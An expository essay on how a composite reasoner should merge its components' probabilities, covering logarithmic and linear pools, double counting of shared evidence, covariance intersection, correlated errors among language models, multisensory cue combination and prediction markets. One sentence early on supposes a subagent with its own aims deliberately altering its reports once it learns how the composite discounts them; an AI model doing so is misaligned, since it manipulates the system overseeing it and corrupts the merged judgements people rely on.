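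Bradley's result doesn't conflict with Romeijn's, because Romeijn's listener wouldn't simply adopt the other person's opinion. The two results make different assumptions about whether a report might be worthless. Averaging suits a composite that thinks a component may be uninformative but can't tell when it is. If every component reliably conditions a shared prior on real evidence, averaging wastes some of that evidence.

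### The cost of modelling every component

A full supra-Bayesian composite avoids choosing between these assumptions, but its model can be enormous. Suppose ten components answer a yes-or-no question, each with one of eleven probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. There are $11^{10}$ combinations of reports, or about 26 billion, and the model needs a likelihood for each combination under "yes" and under "no". If the reports are independent given the answer, 200 numbers are enough. If the components also share a prior and condition on their evidence reliably, the composite needs only that prior, because each report's likelihood ratio follows from the report itself. The prior-corrected product needs so few numbers because it makes these assumptions, and a composite that can't justify them needs a larger model.

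The model may also need to include opinions about other people's opinions, and opinions about those, since Bradley points out that these can be evidence too. He remarks that supra-Bayesians have to be "cognitive super-Humans". Pettigrew and Weisberg add that a listener may never have considered how much weight a columnist's opinion deserves. Such a listener has no prior to update, and even one who has the priors may find the calculation too demanding.

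A composite has some advantages over a person reading a newspaper. It may consult the same components thousands of times, so it can estimate the 200 numbers from past reports and outcomes. Its designer may also know what each component observes, and therefore which reports are independent. But the record of past reports is useful only while the components keep behaving the same way. A component that learns will change how often it reports 0.9 when the answer is "yes". A subagent with its own aims may deliberately change its reports once it discovers how the composite discounts them.

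## Shared evidence and double counting

The prior-corrected product is exact only if the components' evidence is independent given the truth. Components that have read some of the same documents don't meet this condition, and multiplying their probabilities counts their shared evidence more than once.

Suppose two components start from even odds on some claim. Both read the same news report, which favours the claim with a likelihood ratio of 2. Each then finds a clue of its own, also with a ratio of 2, so each reports odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80. Together, the three pieces of evidence support odds of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 0.89. Multiplying the components' odds gives 16 to 1, or 0.94, because it counts the news report twice. Dividing by the prior doesn't correct this, since the prior was even and the components read the report only afterwards.

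The error grows with the number of components. If ten of them read the report and each finds its own clue, the correct odds are about 2,000 to 1, but the product gives about a million to 1. The error is even larger with exact copies, because ten copies of one component at 4 to 1 have no more evidence than the original. The correct odds remain 4 to 1, but the product is again about a million to 1. A composite that multiplied could become nearly certain of anything it mildly believed by running the same component ten times.

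For any multiplying rule, one can work out how often each piece of evidence counts. If component *i* has exponent $a_i$, a piece of evidence with likelihoods $\lambda_e(s)$ enters the merged belief as

$$\lambda_e(s)^{A_e}, \qquad A_e = \sum_{i \text{ holds } e} a_i.$$

The correct value of $A_e$ is 1. With the plain product, $A_e$ is the number of components that hold the evidence. With the logarithmic pool, $A_e$ is the combined weight of those components, which can't exceed 1. The logarithmic pool therefore never double counts, and splitting a component into two copies that share its weight doesn't change the result. But if only one component holds a piece of evidence, the pool counts that evidence only by that component's weight. In the example above, the report counts fully and each clue counts half, so the merged odds are 2 × √2 × √2, or 4 to 1.

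### Half the data

Pettigrew and Weisberg illustrate this loss with two people who start with the same prior over the possible biases of a coin. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. If *b* is the probability of heads, their evidence has likelihoods proportional to $b^{70}(1-b)^{30}$ and $b^{30}(1-b)^{70}$. The square root of their product is $b^{50}(1-b)^{50}$, the likelihood of 50 heads in 100 tosses, even though the two people have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses between them.

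The logarithmic pool centres on the right bias but is too wide. With a uniform prior, its standard deviation is about 0.049 when it should be about 0.035. The linear pool is much worse, because it peaks near 0.7 and 0.3, which the combined data make very unlikely. If 50 people pool their beliefs, the logarithmic pool counts each toss as a fiftieth of a toss.

Pettigrew and Weisberg generalize the result by giving both people an exponent α. The merged belief then reflects a sample α times the true size, so an exponent of one recovers all 200 tosses. They still see a reason to use one half, because people often pool more than once. Suppose two people each toss once and pool, then do both again. One person gets heads then tails, and the other gets tails twice. With exponents of one, both people's beliefs include the first two tosses after the first round, so the second round counts those tosses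 twice. They end up believing what they would after two heads in six tosses, when there was actually one head in four. With exponents of one half, the proportion of heads stays correct however often they pool, although the sample still counts as half its size.

If everyone pools after every toss, they can avoid both problems by exaggerating new private evidence before pooling, so that each person in a group of *n* treats one head as *n* heads. The logarithmic pool then shrinks the exaggerated evidence back to its proper size, while the belief that everyone already shares keeps a total exponent of one. Pettigrew and Weisberg use this to explain simulations by the philosopher Igor Douven, in which groups that pooled geometrically did better when their members overreacted to their own coin tosses. When they reran the simulations with 50 agents, accuracy improved with a large bonus for whichever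 hypothesis best fitted the latest toss, but with five agents the best bonus was zero. Exaggerating by the size of the group is better on average than any such bonus, because it gives the same result as conditioning on everyone's tosses.

The logarithmic pool avoids counting shared evidence more than once, but its probabilities can still be far too high. Suppose ten components all read a report that favours a claim by 16 to 1, and each also finds its own clue that counts against the claim by 2 to 1. Every component reports odds of 8 to 1, so the logarithmic pool gives the claim a probability of 0.89. The ten clues together count against the claim by 1,024 to 1, so the correct odds are 1 to 64, or a probability of about 0.015. The error arises because the pool gives the ten private clues the combined weight of one.

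### Exponents between the extremes

Numerical estimates show more exactly how the right exponent depends on the overlap. Suppose two components estimate the same quantity, each with a normally distributed error of variance 1, and their errors have correlation *r*. The average of the estimates has an error variance of

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(1 + 1 + 2r) = \frac{1+r}{2}.$$

Multiplying the two bell curves adds their precisions, where precision is one divided by the variance. The product has precision 2, so its variance is 1/2, whatever *r* is. If *r* is 0.5, the true variance is 0.75, so the product is overconfident. The logarithmic pool with equal weights gives a variance of 1, as if the second estimate had added nothing.

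For *n* estimates with the same correlation between every pair, the average has variance $[1 + (n-1)r]/n$. Giving each component an exponent *a* produces a bell curve with variance $1/(na)$, so the variance is right when

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

The exponent *a* is 1 when errors are independent, which gives the plain product, and $1/n$ when they are identical, which gives the logarithmic pool. The exponents sum to *na*, the effective number of independent components, which approaches $1/r$ as *n* grows.

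| Correlation between ten components | Exponent for each | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1 |

Ten components with a correlation of 0.1 between them provide only about as much evidence as five independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, any number of components provides no more evidence than two independent ones.

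No fixed exponent on the odds is right in every case. In the news report example, raising each component's odds of 4 to 1 to the power 0.75 and multiplying the results gives the correct 8 to 1. If both private clues had instead counted against the claim by 2 to 1, each would have cancelled the news report and left its component at even odds. The correct answer would then be 1 to 2, but no exponent can produce it, because even odds raised to any power are still even. An intermediate exponent is therefore a compromise, which a composite can choose to work well on average over many questions.

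If the composite has a record of past questions, it can choose the exponents that would have made its merged forecasts most accurate. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, did this for pairs of language models, using questions about real events from ForecastBench. They multiplied each model's log odds by its own nonnegative coefficient, which is equivalent to giving it an exponent, and added the results, without requiring the coefficients to sum to a fixed total. They fitted the coefficients on half the questions and tested them on the rest. The merged forecast was at least as accurate as both members' forecasts for 91% of the 1,121 pairs, compared with 61% for a logarithmic pool with equal weights.

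However, a weighted sum of the probabilities did better. It matched or beat the best single model in the comparison group for 28% of pairs, compared with 7% for the fitted exponents. Its coefficients were also free, so it could scale every forecast down, which a linear pool can't do. That may explain part of its advantage. Exponents always leave a pair of forecasts of 0.5 at 0.5, so they can't correct for models that generally give "yes" too high a probability.

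A simpler method averages the components' log odds and multiplies the average by a single fitted factor, which equals the sum of the exponents. A factor of 1 gives the logarithmic pool, and a factor of *n*, the number of components, gives the plain product. The forum post *Aggregating forecasts* cites an estimate that the most accurate factor lies between 1.161 and 3.921. Earlier work cited by Peng and colleagues suggests that a factor above 1 may partly correct for overcautious forecasters.

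Composites without a record need another basis for choosing exponents. Kárný (2026), in *Occam's Razor in Pooling of Probability Densities*, derives them from the distributions themselves, using an optimization that keeps the merged distribution close to its sources. He interprets each exponent as the trust placed in a source. But his exponents sum to one wherever he multiplies, so they protect against double counting but don't give independent evidence its full combined weight.

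### Dividing out what the components share

Engineers face the same problem when several sensors track one object and send each other their estimates. If they know what the sensors have in common, they can remove it exactly. Suppose two radar stations each estimate a ship's position from 100 equally good measurements, 50 of which came from a third station that transmitted to both. The two stations keep a copy of the estimate based on those 50. To merge their current estimates, they multiply them and divide by the common one:

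$$P(s) \propto \frac{P_1(s)\,P_2(s)}{P_{\text{common}}(s)}.$$

For bell curves, this means adding the two precisions and subtracting the common one. The result has the precision of 100 + 100 − 50 = 150 measurements, the number actually taken. Discounting with exponents can't match this. The stations' errors have a correlation of 0.5, so averaging their estimates gives the precision of about 133 measurements. The right exponents can make the stated variance correct, but the average still gives each shared measurement twice the weight of the others.

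The prior-corrected product is the special case in which the components share only the prior. The method also prevents double counting when people pool repeatedly. After two people first pool, both hold the merged belief, so they store it and divide it out the next time they pool. In the coin example, this removes the repeated head and tail and leaves the correct total of one head in four tosses.

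The hard part is knowing what to divide by. If station A sends its estimate to B, B sends a merged estimate to C, and C reports back to A, then A receives some of its own measurements mixed with everyone else's. It can remove them only if someone has kept track of where each part came from. The lecture notes *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* observe that tracking such correlations isn't always possible. Two stations can also make correlated errors without exchanging any data, for example if both assume the ship is sailing straight when it has turned.

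A single reasoner can also count the same evidence twice. Belief propagation is an algorithm that calculates probabilities in a network of linked variables. Each variable sends its neighbours a message summarizing the evidence it has received, and multiplies the messages it receives. Its message to a neighbour leaves out whatever came from that neighbour, which has the same effect as dividing out the common estimate. This prevents double counting if the network has no loops, because evidence then has only one route to each variable. If three variables are linked in a triangle, evidence about one can travel around the other two and be counted again as if it were independent. People still run the algorithm on networks with loops, where it is called loopy belief propagation, but its answers are then approximate and often overconfident.

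### Covariance intersection

Covariance intersection is a method for merging estimates when nobody knows how their errors are correlated. Each estimate $x_i$ comes with a covariance matrix $C_i$, which records the variance of its error in each direction and how errors in different directions go together. The method chooses a number ω between 0 and 1 and calculates

$$C^{-1} = \omega\, C_1^{-1} + (1-\omega)\, C_2^{-1},$$

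$$x = C\left[\omega\, C_1^{-1} x_1 + (1-\omega)\, C_2^{-1} x_2\right].$$

These formulas give the logarithmic pool of two bell curves. Removing the factors ω and 1 − ω would turn them into the formulas for multiplying the curves. Engineers usually choose ω to make the determinant of *C* as small as possible, which minimizes the size of the uncertainty region around the merged estimate.

The method guarantees that *C* is never smaller than the true error covariance, whatever the correlation between the two errors, provided that $C_1$ and $C_2$ are not themselves too small. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* calls such an estimate conservative. The one-dimensional case with equal variances shows why the guarantee holds. If both errors have variance 1, covariance intersection always gives a variance of 1, while the true variance of any weighted average of the errors is at most 1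 and reaches 1 only if the errors are identical.

That is also a drawback, because if the errors are independent, the true variance is only 1/2 when ω is 1/2, and the composite's reported variance doesn't reflect this. With unequal variances in one dimension, minimizing the reported variance means giving all the weight to the more precise estimate.

The method is more useful when the components have different strengths. Suppose one sensor has an error variance of 1 from east to west and 4 from north to south, while the other has the reverse. Setting ω to 1/2 gives a precision of (1 + 1/4)/2 in each direction, which is a variance of 1.6. The determinant of the covariance matrix falls from 4 to 2.56, so the merged estimate has a smaller region of uncertainty than either sensor's estimate. If the errors were known to be independent, multiplying would give a variance of 0.8 in each direction.

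Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues, in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, prove that covariance intersection gives the best possible bound for two estimates if nothing is known about their correlation. It isn't necessarily the best for three or more. Complete ignorance is also a strong assumption, and a composite that can rule out nearly identical errors among its subagents has some reason to use larger exponents.

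### How correlated language models are

Language models are natural components for a composite, but they learn from much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make the same mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On another set, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company tended to agree more on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

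*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly finds that when models fail on a legal question, they choose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so the majority sometimes outvoted a correct model.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions such a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. Over 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. With that correlation, the formula for the effective number gives about 2.2 votes, and at most 2.6 for any number of similar models. Some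 items are harder than others, which would produce some correlation even if the models erred independently. To test how much, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty measured this way explains little of the original correlation.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shopping, reports an average error correlation of 0.36 among 21 combinations of model and prompt. The average was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so changing the model made the errors more independent than changing the prompt did.

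Repeated answers from one model add even less. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 openly available models to estimate quantities that one can only roughly guess. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions and measured errors in powers of ten. The correlation between errors was 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.59 for answers from different models. On a given question, a model's answers scatter independently around a typical answer, which is often wrong. Averaging removes only the scatter, so averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%.

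| Study | Components | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 answers from one model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 answers from different models | 0.59 | 1.65 |

Debate between the models didn't help much either. Three rounds reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but left their shared error nearly unchanged. A composite that treated their closer agreement as a sign of better evidence would become more confident but not more accurate.

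*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, on 568 resolved forecasting questions. Spiro concludes that the three work almost as a single forecaster, but the correlation is weak evidence that they share information. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), and the outcome is the same for every model, which alone creates a large correlation. In the earlier example, two components share a prior of 0.2 and each runs an independent test that is right 80% of the time. Their errors, measured in Spiro's way, have a correlation of about 0.74, although the prior-corrected product is exactly right for them. Spiro's figure therefore can't be used in the formula for exponents.

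Some results are more favourable to combining models. The *SynthAVE* panel beat every member. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, finds that averaging ten forecasts does much better than picking one at random, with diminishing returns beyond a handful. Partly correlated errors should produce this pattern, and *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives limits on how much adding more equally correlated models can help.

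### What this means for multiplying

Kohli's results allow a rough test of the exponents. The nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average. Suppose a composite treats each judge's answer as a probability of 0.675 for the chosen label, splits the rest equally between the other two, and starts with all three labels equally likely. When all nine agree, the plain product gives about a 1 in 190,000 chance that they are wrong. The logarithmic pool gives 32.5%, the same as for a single judge. Exponents that total 2.18, the effective number, give about 8%. Unanimous panels were in fact wrong on 9.1% of items. The 8% estimate is this close partly by luck, since the labels weren't equally common, but the plain product's estimate is too low by a factor of thousands.

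A composite of language models should therefore use exponents much nearer to those of the logarithmic pool than to one, and estimate them from its own record. It also needs to revise them when it replaces its models. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, so exponents fitted to an older set of models could be too large for a better set.

Dividing out the common information is rarely possible here, because nobody knows what the shared training data alone would support on a given question. A designer can avoid part of the problem by giving each copy of a model different, independent documents and asking only for the likelihood ratio of those documents. The model's background knowledge then goes in once, as the prior. But if the model tends to misread a certain kind of evidence, every copy will still share that tendency.

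## Multiplying within a hypothesis and averaging across hypotheses

A composite often can't tell whether its components' reports are independent, so it can treat each explanation of how the reports arose as a rival hypothesis. For each hypothesis, it multiplies the evidence that would be independent if that hypothesis were true. It then averages the results, weighting each hypothesis by its probability given the reports.

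Suppose two components each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and "yes" and "no" start out equally likely. Both components answer "yes". If they worked independently, their 4-to-1 odds multiply to 16 to 1, so the probability that "yes" is correct is 0.94. If the second copied the first, its answer adds no information and the probability is 0.80. The composite initially considers independence and copying equally likely. Copying guarantees agreement, whereas independent components would agree only 68% of the time, so seeing them agree raises the probability of copying to about 0.60. Averaging the two results with these updated weights gives 0.40 × 0.94 + 0.60 × 0.80, or about 0.86.

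In general, for accounts $A_1, \dots, A_m$ and a set of reports *r*,

$$P(s \mid r) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} P(A_k \mid r)\, \frac{P(s \mid A_k)\, P(r \mid s, A_k)}{Z_k}, \qquad P(A_k \mid r) \propto P(A_k)\, Z_k.$$

If the reports are independent given *s* under an account $A_k$, then $P(r \mid s, A_k)$ is the product of the probabilities of the individual reports. The rescaling factor $Z_k$ is the probability of the reports under that account. The result is a linear pool with learning weights, in which accounts replace components.

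### Sight and touch

Perception is a good test case because we can treat a person's senses as components that estimate properties of the same scene. Ernst and Banks (2002) studied the multiplying step on its own. Four people judged the height of a raised bar, on average 55 mm tall, by sight, by touch between finger and thumb, or by both. The bar was virtual, so the experimenters could make the image less reliable by adding noise to its depth.

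They first measured the smallest difference in height that people could reliably detect with each sense alone. By touch it was about 8.5% of the bar's height. By sight it was about 4% when the image was clear and 20% when it was noisiest.

Multiplying two bell curves weights each sense's estimate by its precision. Given these figures, vision should get a weight of about 0.82 with the clear image and 0.15 with the noisiest. People should also detect smaller differences with both senses than with either alone, about 3.6% and 7.8% in the two cases. To measure the actual weights, the experimenters made the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm, and no participant noticed the mismatch. The measured weights and detectable differences were both close to the predictions. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so people must have adjusted their weights within the one second each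 bar was present.

Ernst and Banks suggest how a brain could do this without calculating any weights. Suppose one population of neurons responds to seen heights and another to felt heights, and each neuron responds most strongly to a particular height. A clear image produces a sharp peak of activity, and a noisy one spreads the activity out. Multiplying the two patterns point by point gives a peak closer to the sharper of the two original peaks.

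The experiment counts against a linear pool with fixed weights, because that pool's average estimate would stay at the same relative position between the two senses' estimates however noisy the image became. But the experiment can't distinguish the plain product from the logarithmic pool. A logarithmic pool with exponents of one half would produce the same height estimates with less confidence, and the experiment didn't measure confidence.

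The participants also had little reason to doubt that they were seeing and feeling the same bar, since the two heights never differed by more than 11%. Ernst and Banks thought people might discount one of the senses if the difference were larger.

### One source or two

A ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the puppet because the audience assumes that the moving mouth and the voice share a source. The illusion would be less convincing if the puppet were at the other end of the stage. *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (Körding, Beierholm and colleagues, 2007) models an observer who considers whether a sight and a sound share one source or come from two independent sources.

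Under the first account, the observer multiplies the visual and auditory evidence to get a fused estimate of position. Under the second, what the observer sees is irrelevant to where the sound came from, so the observer estimates the sound's position from hearing alone. Both estimates also use a prior over positions. To minimize expected squared error, the observer averages the two estimates, weighting each by the probability of its account.

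Suppose each cue has an error variance of 1, sources have a bell-shaped prior centred on zero with a variance of 100, and the two accounts start out equally likely. The first cue is at 0 and the second at *d*. The odds of a common source are then

$$\frac{P(\text{one source} \mid 0, d)}{P(\text{two sources} \mid 0, d)} \approx 7.12\, e^{-0.246\, d^2}.$$

The odds in favour of one source are above 7 to 1 when *d* is zero, because two independent sources would rarely be so close together. They fall quickly as the gap grows, since one source could produce a large gap only through unusually large errors. The best estimate for the first source is 0 if there are two sources and *d*/2.01 if there is only one. The latter is slightly less than halfway to the second cue because the prior pulls it towards zero.

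| Gap between cues | Probability of one source | Estimate if there is one source | Averaged estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 1.49 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 1.99 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 2.99 | 0.003 |

A cue at 1 pulls the first estimate further than a cue at 4 does. The pull is greatest, at about 0.76, when the gap is 2.4. No multiplying rule with fixed exponents can reproduce this pattern, because under such a rule quadrupling the gap always quadruples the pull.

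Körding and colleagues tested the model on 19 people who saw a brief flash and heard a brief noise at the same time. Each could come from any of five positions spanning 20 degrees, and people pressed keys to report where they perceived each one. The model has only four adjustable numbers: the error of each sense, the spread of the prior over positions, and the prior probability of a common source. It explained 97% of the variance in the responses.

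It also fitted better than the alternatives, as measured by the natural logarithm of the probability of a person's responses under each model. A difference of 11 means the responses are about 60,000 times more probable under one model than the other.

| Model | Average log probability relative to the best model |
|---|---|
| Average over both accounts | 0 |
| Weigh both accounts, but report the most probable position | −11 |
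| Two earlier models with other priors linking sight and sound | −18 and −22 |
| Always assume two sources | −25 |
| Always assume one source | −311 |

Always assuming one source did far worse than always assuming two. The experiment's design probably contributed, since the flash and the noise came from different positions in 20 of the 25 possible pairings. The fitted prior probability of a common source was also low, at 0.28.

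In an earlier experiment, people who reported separate sources for a light and a sound tended to point slightly away from the light when asked where the sound was, as if the light had repelled the sound. Körding and colleagues show that the model predicts this without any repulsion. Suppose the light is 5 degrees to the right of the sound. On some trials, errors in hearing make the sound seem further right, close to the light, and the person reports one source. The remaining trials, when the person reports two, are mostly those in which errors made the sound seem further left. The model explained 87% of the variance in how far the light shifted people's answers toward or away from it.

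### Whether people average

These results suggest that people consider both accounts, but they may not average them on every trial. They might instead choose the more probable account and ignore the other, or choose one at random in proportion to its probability, a strategy psychologists call probability matching.

With a gap of 3 in the example above, an observer who averages always answers 0.65. An observer who selects always answers 0, and one who matches answers 1.49 on 44% of trials and 0 on the rest. The expected squared errors are 1.32 for averaging, 1.75 for selecting and 1.87 for matching. Matching and averaging produce the same mean answer, so telling them apart requires looking at the whole distribution of answers.

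Wozny, Beierholm and Shams (2010), in *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception*, did this with a similar task and 146 people. One strategy fitted clearly better than the others for 110 of them, with matching best for 82, averaging for 18 and selecting for 10. Wozny and colleagues suggest that matching may help people discover patterns in a changing environment, even though it is less accurate in a stable one.

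Later studies differ on how common matching is. Liu, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference*, collected 3,000 trials from each of 15 people. Matching generally fitted best, but averaging fitted almost as well, and often just as well. In *Did you see the sound?*, a study of people with low vision and people with normal sight, averaging was the best fit for 59% of participants, selecting for 24% and matching for 18%.

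The fits also depend heavily on assumptions unrelated to strategy. Most models assume that a sense is equally precise in every direction and that the prior over positions is a single bell curve. Liu and colleagues found that these assumptions fitted their data poorly. People were much more precise straight ahead than to the side, and their prior had a narrow central peak with broad tails. Changing these assumptions affected the fit more than changing the strategy did. Wozny and colleagues used the standard assumptions, so their classification of individuals may be less reliable than it looks.

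People may also use a simpler rule to decide whether there is one source. In *Bayesian comparison of explicit and implicit causal inference strategies*, Acerbi, Dokka and colleagues (2018) gave 11 people cues to their direction of movement from vision and from the vestibular sense in the inner ear. In one task, people said whether the cues indicated the same direction. In another, they said whether the vestibular cue indicated left or right.

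The researchers compared full Bayesian inference with a rule that assumes one source whenever the cues are within a fixed distance of each other. Unlike a Bayesian, someone using the fixed rule doesn't tolerate larger gaps when the cues are noisier. Data from the first task alone favoured the Bayesian model. When the researchers combined all the data, the probability of being the most common strategy was 0.79 for the fixed rule and 0.13 for Bayesian inference. A model that always fused the cues in the second task did worse than either.

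Brain recordings give some support to averaging. *The neural dynamics of hierarchical Bayesian causal inference in multisensory perception* (Rohe, Ehlis and Noppeney, 2019) measured electrical brain activity while people experienced sequences of flashes and beeps. The activity first reflected separate counts of flashes and beeps, and later an average of the separate and fused estimates. This kind of evidence is indirect. *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, for example, trained a program to recover estimates from brain scans, but calculated those estimates from a model fitted to each person's answers. A match shows that brain activity correlates with the average, but not how the brain computes that average.

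The behavioural evidence therefore supports the two-level structure better than it supports averaging. People rely less on one sense to interpret another as the gap between the cues grows, but they may do so by switching between hypotheses or using a fixed cut-off.

### Many views of one puzzle

Sometimes a designer knows which hypothesis is true and only needs to multiply the beliefs within it. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) describes such a system for solving ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver must apply the same rule to a new grid and gets two guesses.

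The system uses one language model with 8 billion parameters. It presents each puzzle in 16 versions, rotating or reflecting the grids, swapping colours and reordering the examples. None of these changes affects the underlying rule, so the correct answers to the 16 versions differ only by these known changes. The system searches for every answer that the model gives a probability above 9% in at least one version, which yields about nine candidates per puzzle. It then scores each candidate under 16 new versions and multiplies the scores.

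The model writes its answer one cell at a time and can't go back, so it may make an early mistake and still assign high probability to the rest of the answer. Rotating the puzzle changes which cells come first, so a mistake that is probable in one version can be improbable in another. Suppose a wrong answer gets probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 under two versions, while the right answer gets 0.3 under both. Averaging favours the wrong answer, by 0.455 to 0.3, while multiplying favours the right one, by 0.09 to 0.009.

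Franzen and colleagues compared four ways of combining the scores on the 400 puzzles of the benchmark's public evaluation set, using the same model and candidates each time.

| Way of combining the 16 scores | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Product | 71.6% |
| Minimum | 68.8% |
| Sum | 66.6% |
| Maximum | 63.5% |

The correct answer was among the candidates for 76.0% of the puzzles, and multiplying found it in about 94% of those. Multiplying solved about 20 more puzzles than ranking by the sum, which is the same as ranking by the average. It also came first with every other method of generating candidates that they tried.

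These scores date from May 2025, when 71.6% was the best result they knew of for a system with openly available weights. Frontier models now score close to the maximum on this version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports a score of 97.5% for that model. The comparison between the rules is still informative because only the rule changed, but a stronger model might make fewer of the mistakes that multiplying catches.

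The 16 scores come from one model, so their product would probably be overconfident as a probability. But the system only needs to rank the candidates, and raising every product to the same positive power doesn't change the ranking, so the logarithmic pool with equal weights would have chosen the same answers.

### The number of accounts

Most composites don't know how their components' reports are related, and the number of possible accounts grows quickly with the number of reports. Two cues can come from one source or two. Three cues can be grouped by source in 5 ways, four in 15, five in 52 and ten in 115,975. The composite must multiply separately within each grouping before it can average. Researchers often avoid this by considering only the simplest accounts. The model in *Causal inference shapes crossmodal postdiction in multisensory integration* covers three visual and three auditory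 signals, which could be grouped in 203 ways, but it averages over only two accounts.

Sometimes the composite can average across accounts without listing them all. Suppose each of ten components has a 10% chance of being broken, independently of the others. A broken component answers yes-or-no questions at random, and a working one is right 99% of the time. There are 1,024 accounts of which components are broken, but the composite can average over "broken" and "working" for each component separately, which gives an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.94. It then multiplies as usual, with each answer changing the odds by a factor of about 16 instead of 99. This shortcut fails if one fault can affect several components, or if some components might have copied others.

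When there are too many accounts to list, a composite can sample a few in proportion to their probability and average those. Probability matching is the extreme case of drawing a single sample. In the example with a gap of 3, averaging ten samples instead of one would reduce the expected squared error from 1.87 to about 1.38, close to the 1.32 of the full average. But drawing the samples can take a lot of computation, because the composite first has to find the accounts that fit the reports well.

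## Markets whose prices average beliefs

A composite can also let its components bet against each other and adopt the market price as its belief. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if some event happens. At the equilibrium price, the components together want to buy exactly as many tickets as they want to sell. How much each component bets depends on its probabilities and its attitude to risk. The market therefore pools the components' probabilities, and their attitude to risk determines which pooling rule it follows. The simplest models assume that each component takes the price as given and doesn't treat it as evidence of what the others know.

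A market price pools beliefs sensibly only if traders hold back some of their wealth. Suppose two components have equal wealth, care only about expected money, and give an event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. The optimist spends everything on tickets and the pessimist sells as many as it can cover. The price is then 0.50, and it would still be 0.50 if the optimist's probability were 0.99. If the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.6, the price would be 0.60, so the more confident trader would have no effect on it. *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market* (Pennock and Wellman, 2013; first presented in 1997) describes a similar result in a 1959 model of racetrack betting. The model's inventors called that result pathological.

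### Kelly bettors

A Kelly bettor maximizes the expected logarithm of its wealth. It never risks everything on an uncertain event, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, note that over a long enough series of gambles, a Kelly bettor is practically certain to end up richer than an otherwise identical bettor who uses a different strategy.

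Let π be the price of a "yes" ticket. A "no" ticket then costs 1 − π, because one ticket of each kind always pays exactly $1. Holding such a pair is the same as holding a dollar, so we can treat a bettor with wealth *w* as spending all of it on tickets. If it gives the event probability *p* and spends *x* on "yes", its expected log wealth is

$$p \log \frac{x}{\pi} + (1-p) \log \frac{w-x}{1-\pi}.$$

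This is highest when $x = pw$. A Kelly bettor therefore spends a fraction *p* of its wealth on "yes" and the rest on "no", whatever the price.

Now let the traders' total wealth be 1. If the event happens, the "yes" tickets pay out $\sum_i w_i p_i / \pi$ in total. This has to equal 1, because the traders only pass money among themselves. So

$$\pi = \sum_i w_i\, p_i,$$

which is a linear pool with wealth as the weights. Beygelzimer and her co-authors present this as a simpler derivation of a result by Rubinstein.

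If the two components above start with $60 each, the price is 0.60. After the pairs of "yes" and "no" tickets cancel, the optimist has spent $30 on 50 "yes" tickets, and the pessimist has spent $20 on 50 "no" tickets. If the event happens, the optimist ends up with $80 and the pessimist with $40, or 2/3 and 1/3 of the total. If it doesn't, they end up with $30 and $90.

Trader *i*'s wealth becomes $w_i p_i/\pi$ if the event happens and $w_i(1-p_i)/(1-\pi)$ if it doesn't. Bayesian model averaging updates its weights by the same formulas, so the market revises its prices as a single Bayesian would. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors whose beliefs were spread at random between 0 and 1 and never changed. After an event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, traders with beliefs near 2/3 held most of the wealth. The price still followed the observed frequency closely.

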